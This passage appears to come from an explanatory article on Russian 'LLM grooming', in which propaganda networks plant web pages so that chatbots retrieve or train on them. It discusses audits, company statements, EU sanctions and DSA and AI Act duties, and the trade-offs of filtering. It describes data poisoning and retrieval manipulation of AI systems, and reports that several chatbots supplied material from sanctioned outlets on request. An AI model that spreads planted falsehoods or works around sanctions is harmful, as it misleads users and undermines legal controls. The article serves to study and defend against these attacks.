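The test was easy because NewsGuard apparently chose claims that its database already covered. Even with no failures in 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. NewsGuard also compared its system with ten chatbots rather than with the same model without the filters. The company, which sells both datasets, did not report how often the filters rejected accurate pages or true claims.

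NewsGuard tested the two datasets together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. GDI's test suggests that the debunks contributed more. If a company only blocks bad pages on an obscure subject, the chatbot may find the same claim elsewhere, whereas a debunk gives it evidence against the claim wherever it appears.

If gaps in coverage explain why chatbots cite Pravda pages, as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes, reporters can help by filling those gaps. This is easier than the volume of propaganda suggests. NewsGuard's co-chief executive Steven Brill said the Pravda network had published about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That number is close to 3.6 million articles divided by 207 claims, and would be right only if every article were about one of those claims, but much of the network's output is ordinary news.

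A chatbot may need only one reliable page that ranks well, so corrections don't have to match the propaganda in volume. One page on each of the 207 claims in each of 30 languages would total 6,210 pages, fewer than the network publishes in a day. Publishers can also make their existing reporting easier to find by allowing search crawlers, even if they block those that collect training text.

The reporting itself takes the most work. A journalist can quickly check whether a magazine published a particular story, but may need days to establish who controls a village on the front line, and new claims keep appearing. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers many voids impossible to eliminate and favours filtering out planted material before AI systems use it.

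Companies could also learn from one another's search systems. In the Latvian study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, some assistants cited hostile-state sources much less than others. All of them had access to largely the same web, so the worse ones can probably improve even if those sources stay online.

### What the companies say they do

The companies' public statements contain few details. Nilsson-Julien asked the makers of the five models that Demos had tested with claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation:

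- OpenAI said that some of its teams work to stop influence operations that appear covert or lack credibility.
- A source familiar with Anthropic described a threat intelligence team that looks for foreign influence operations. The source added that Claude presents a range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda.
- Mistral said that it invests continuously in detection and prevention, and that its finished product has built-in reasoning and context scanning that the raw model lacks.
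- Google and xAI had not replied when the article appeared.

In these statements, the companies don't say which sites they exclude, whether they filter propaganda from training data, or how often planted pages reach users. Teams that look for influence operations can catch propagandists who use a company's chatbot to write their posts, as OpenAI did with the Burke Institute. But a groomer who only publishes web pages doesn't need a chatbot account, so these teams may have no account to find.

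Presenting a range of perspectives is reasonable for a policy dispute. It works less well for a made-up event, because it then seems a matter of opinion whether the event happened.

Google and Microsoft responded to particular failures in the NPR test. Their fixes help the next person who asks the same question, but may do nothing to stop a new falsehood.

Public bodies can publish comparisons of AI models that companies don't. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes how the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions in three languages, covering 14 propaganda narratives. Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points. Anthropic's models took the top places, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, was also an Anthropic model and could favour answers similar to its own.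 Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated the grader, but adding a second grader from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

### Sanctions and EU law

The EU began banning Russian state outlets in March 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban on RT France that July. But most sanctioned Kremlin-linked websites are still accessible in Europe, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation covered in UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds*.

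Chatbots offer another way around the ban. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six of them for material from sanctioned outlets. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe provided material only after repeated requests. Meta AI was the only one to refuse, which RSF takes as proof that companies can comply with the sanctions.

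RSF asked the chatbots directly for material from sanctioned outlets, so its test shows how they handle such requests, not how often they include propaganda in ordinary answers. A researcher studying RT's coverage might have good reasons to make the same request. OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would examine them further.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must meet additional duties by January 2027, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, such as those to elections and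 public security.

RSF has called on the EU to investigate whether OpenAI is failing to prevent systemic disinformation risks. As of early December 2026, those additional duties do not yet apply. They fall on OpenAI, not on whoever planted a page. The decision of 31 August named no other chatbot.

Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves pages but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it could extend further. They note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function. They also argue that a risk assessment should consider training data because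 it affects the reliability of what users read. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI would have to examine how planted text can reach users through training as well as through retrieval.

The designation also requires independent audits and gives outsiders access to data. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and how well OpenAI reduces them. Others, including researchers at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites.

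The most useful data for research on grooming would be a sample of real questions in each EU language, with the pages ChatGPT retrieved for each. Outside auditors now mostly write their own questions and see only the links the chatbot shows.

The AI Act is less useful against planted text. *TildeOpen LLM* describes the duties it has placed on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and publish information about their training content. Under the accompanying code of practice, they should also exclude websites known for copyright infringement. None of these duties requires removing propaganda. The published information may not help outsiders check for it either, since Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists no individual sites.

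### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Even trained annotators often disagree about propaganda. In *SWARM*, two people labelled each page and a third settled any disagreement, which was needed for 16% of the pages that two people had coded. They rarely disagreed about concrete claims, such as whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology (5%), but differed much more often about whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions (25%) or whether Western media censor important information (24%). People who have never read a Russian website hold opinions on both questions. A filter that removes one answer to them removes lawful political opinion, some of it from newspapers like *taz*.

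It is safer to filter pages by who published them and how the publisher behaves than by the opinions they contain. A developer can exclude a network for hiding its operators and copying articles onto dozens of sites, without having to decide whether sanctions work. This would leave many Kremlin-friendly opinions in the data, and those that people sincerely hold should stay there.

Someone has to decide which sites to block. EU sanctions come from a public decision that an outlet can challenge in court, as RT France did. A private company's ratings may be more current, but a small publisher with a bad rating may have no comparable way to appeal. If developers agree to remove any domain that a national regulator has banned, a government that jails journalists could have their newspapers removed too. A developer could reduce that risk by accepting only lists that independent courts can review.

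Strict filters could harm speakers of small languages more than speakers of large ones. Tilde left Catalan, Welsh and Basque out of its model, mainly because it found too little high-quality text. Tighter filtering would leave even less text in such languages, and developers might drop more of them. Their speakers would then depend on other companies' models, which may have been trained without any propaganda filter, even though the Pravda network has opened sites in Catalan, Welsh and Basque.

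Alarm about grooming can help the people who do it. John Mark Dougan's boast about infecting the world's AI may have begun as a garbled NewsGuard statistic. A propaganda contractor could show its client any headline about "infected" chatbots as proof of success, even if no answers had changed. Such headlines may also lead people to distrust accurate answers.

Keeping quiet about chatbots' failures would also do harm. Tilde used published investigations to justify its filter, and Google and Microsoft fixed some answers only after journalists showed them the failures. If auditors reported the failure rate for ordinary questions alongside the rate for obscure ones, companies would get the same information and propagandists would have less to boast about.
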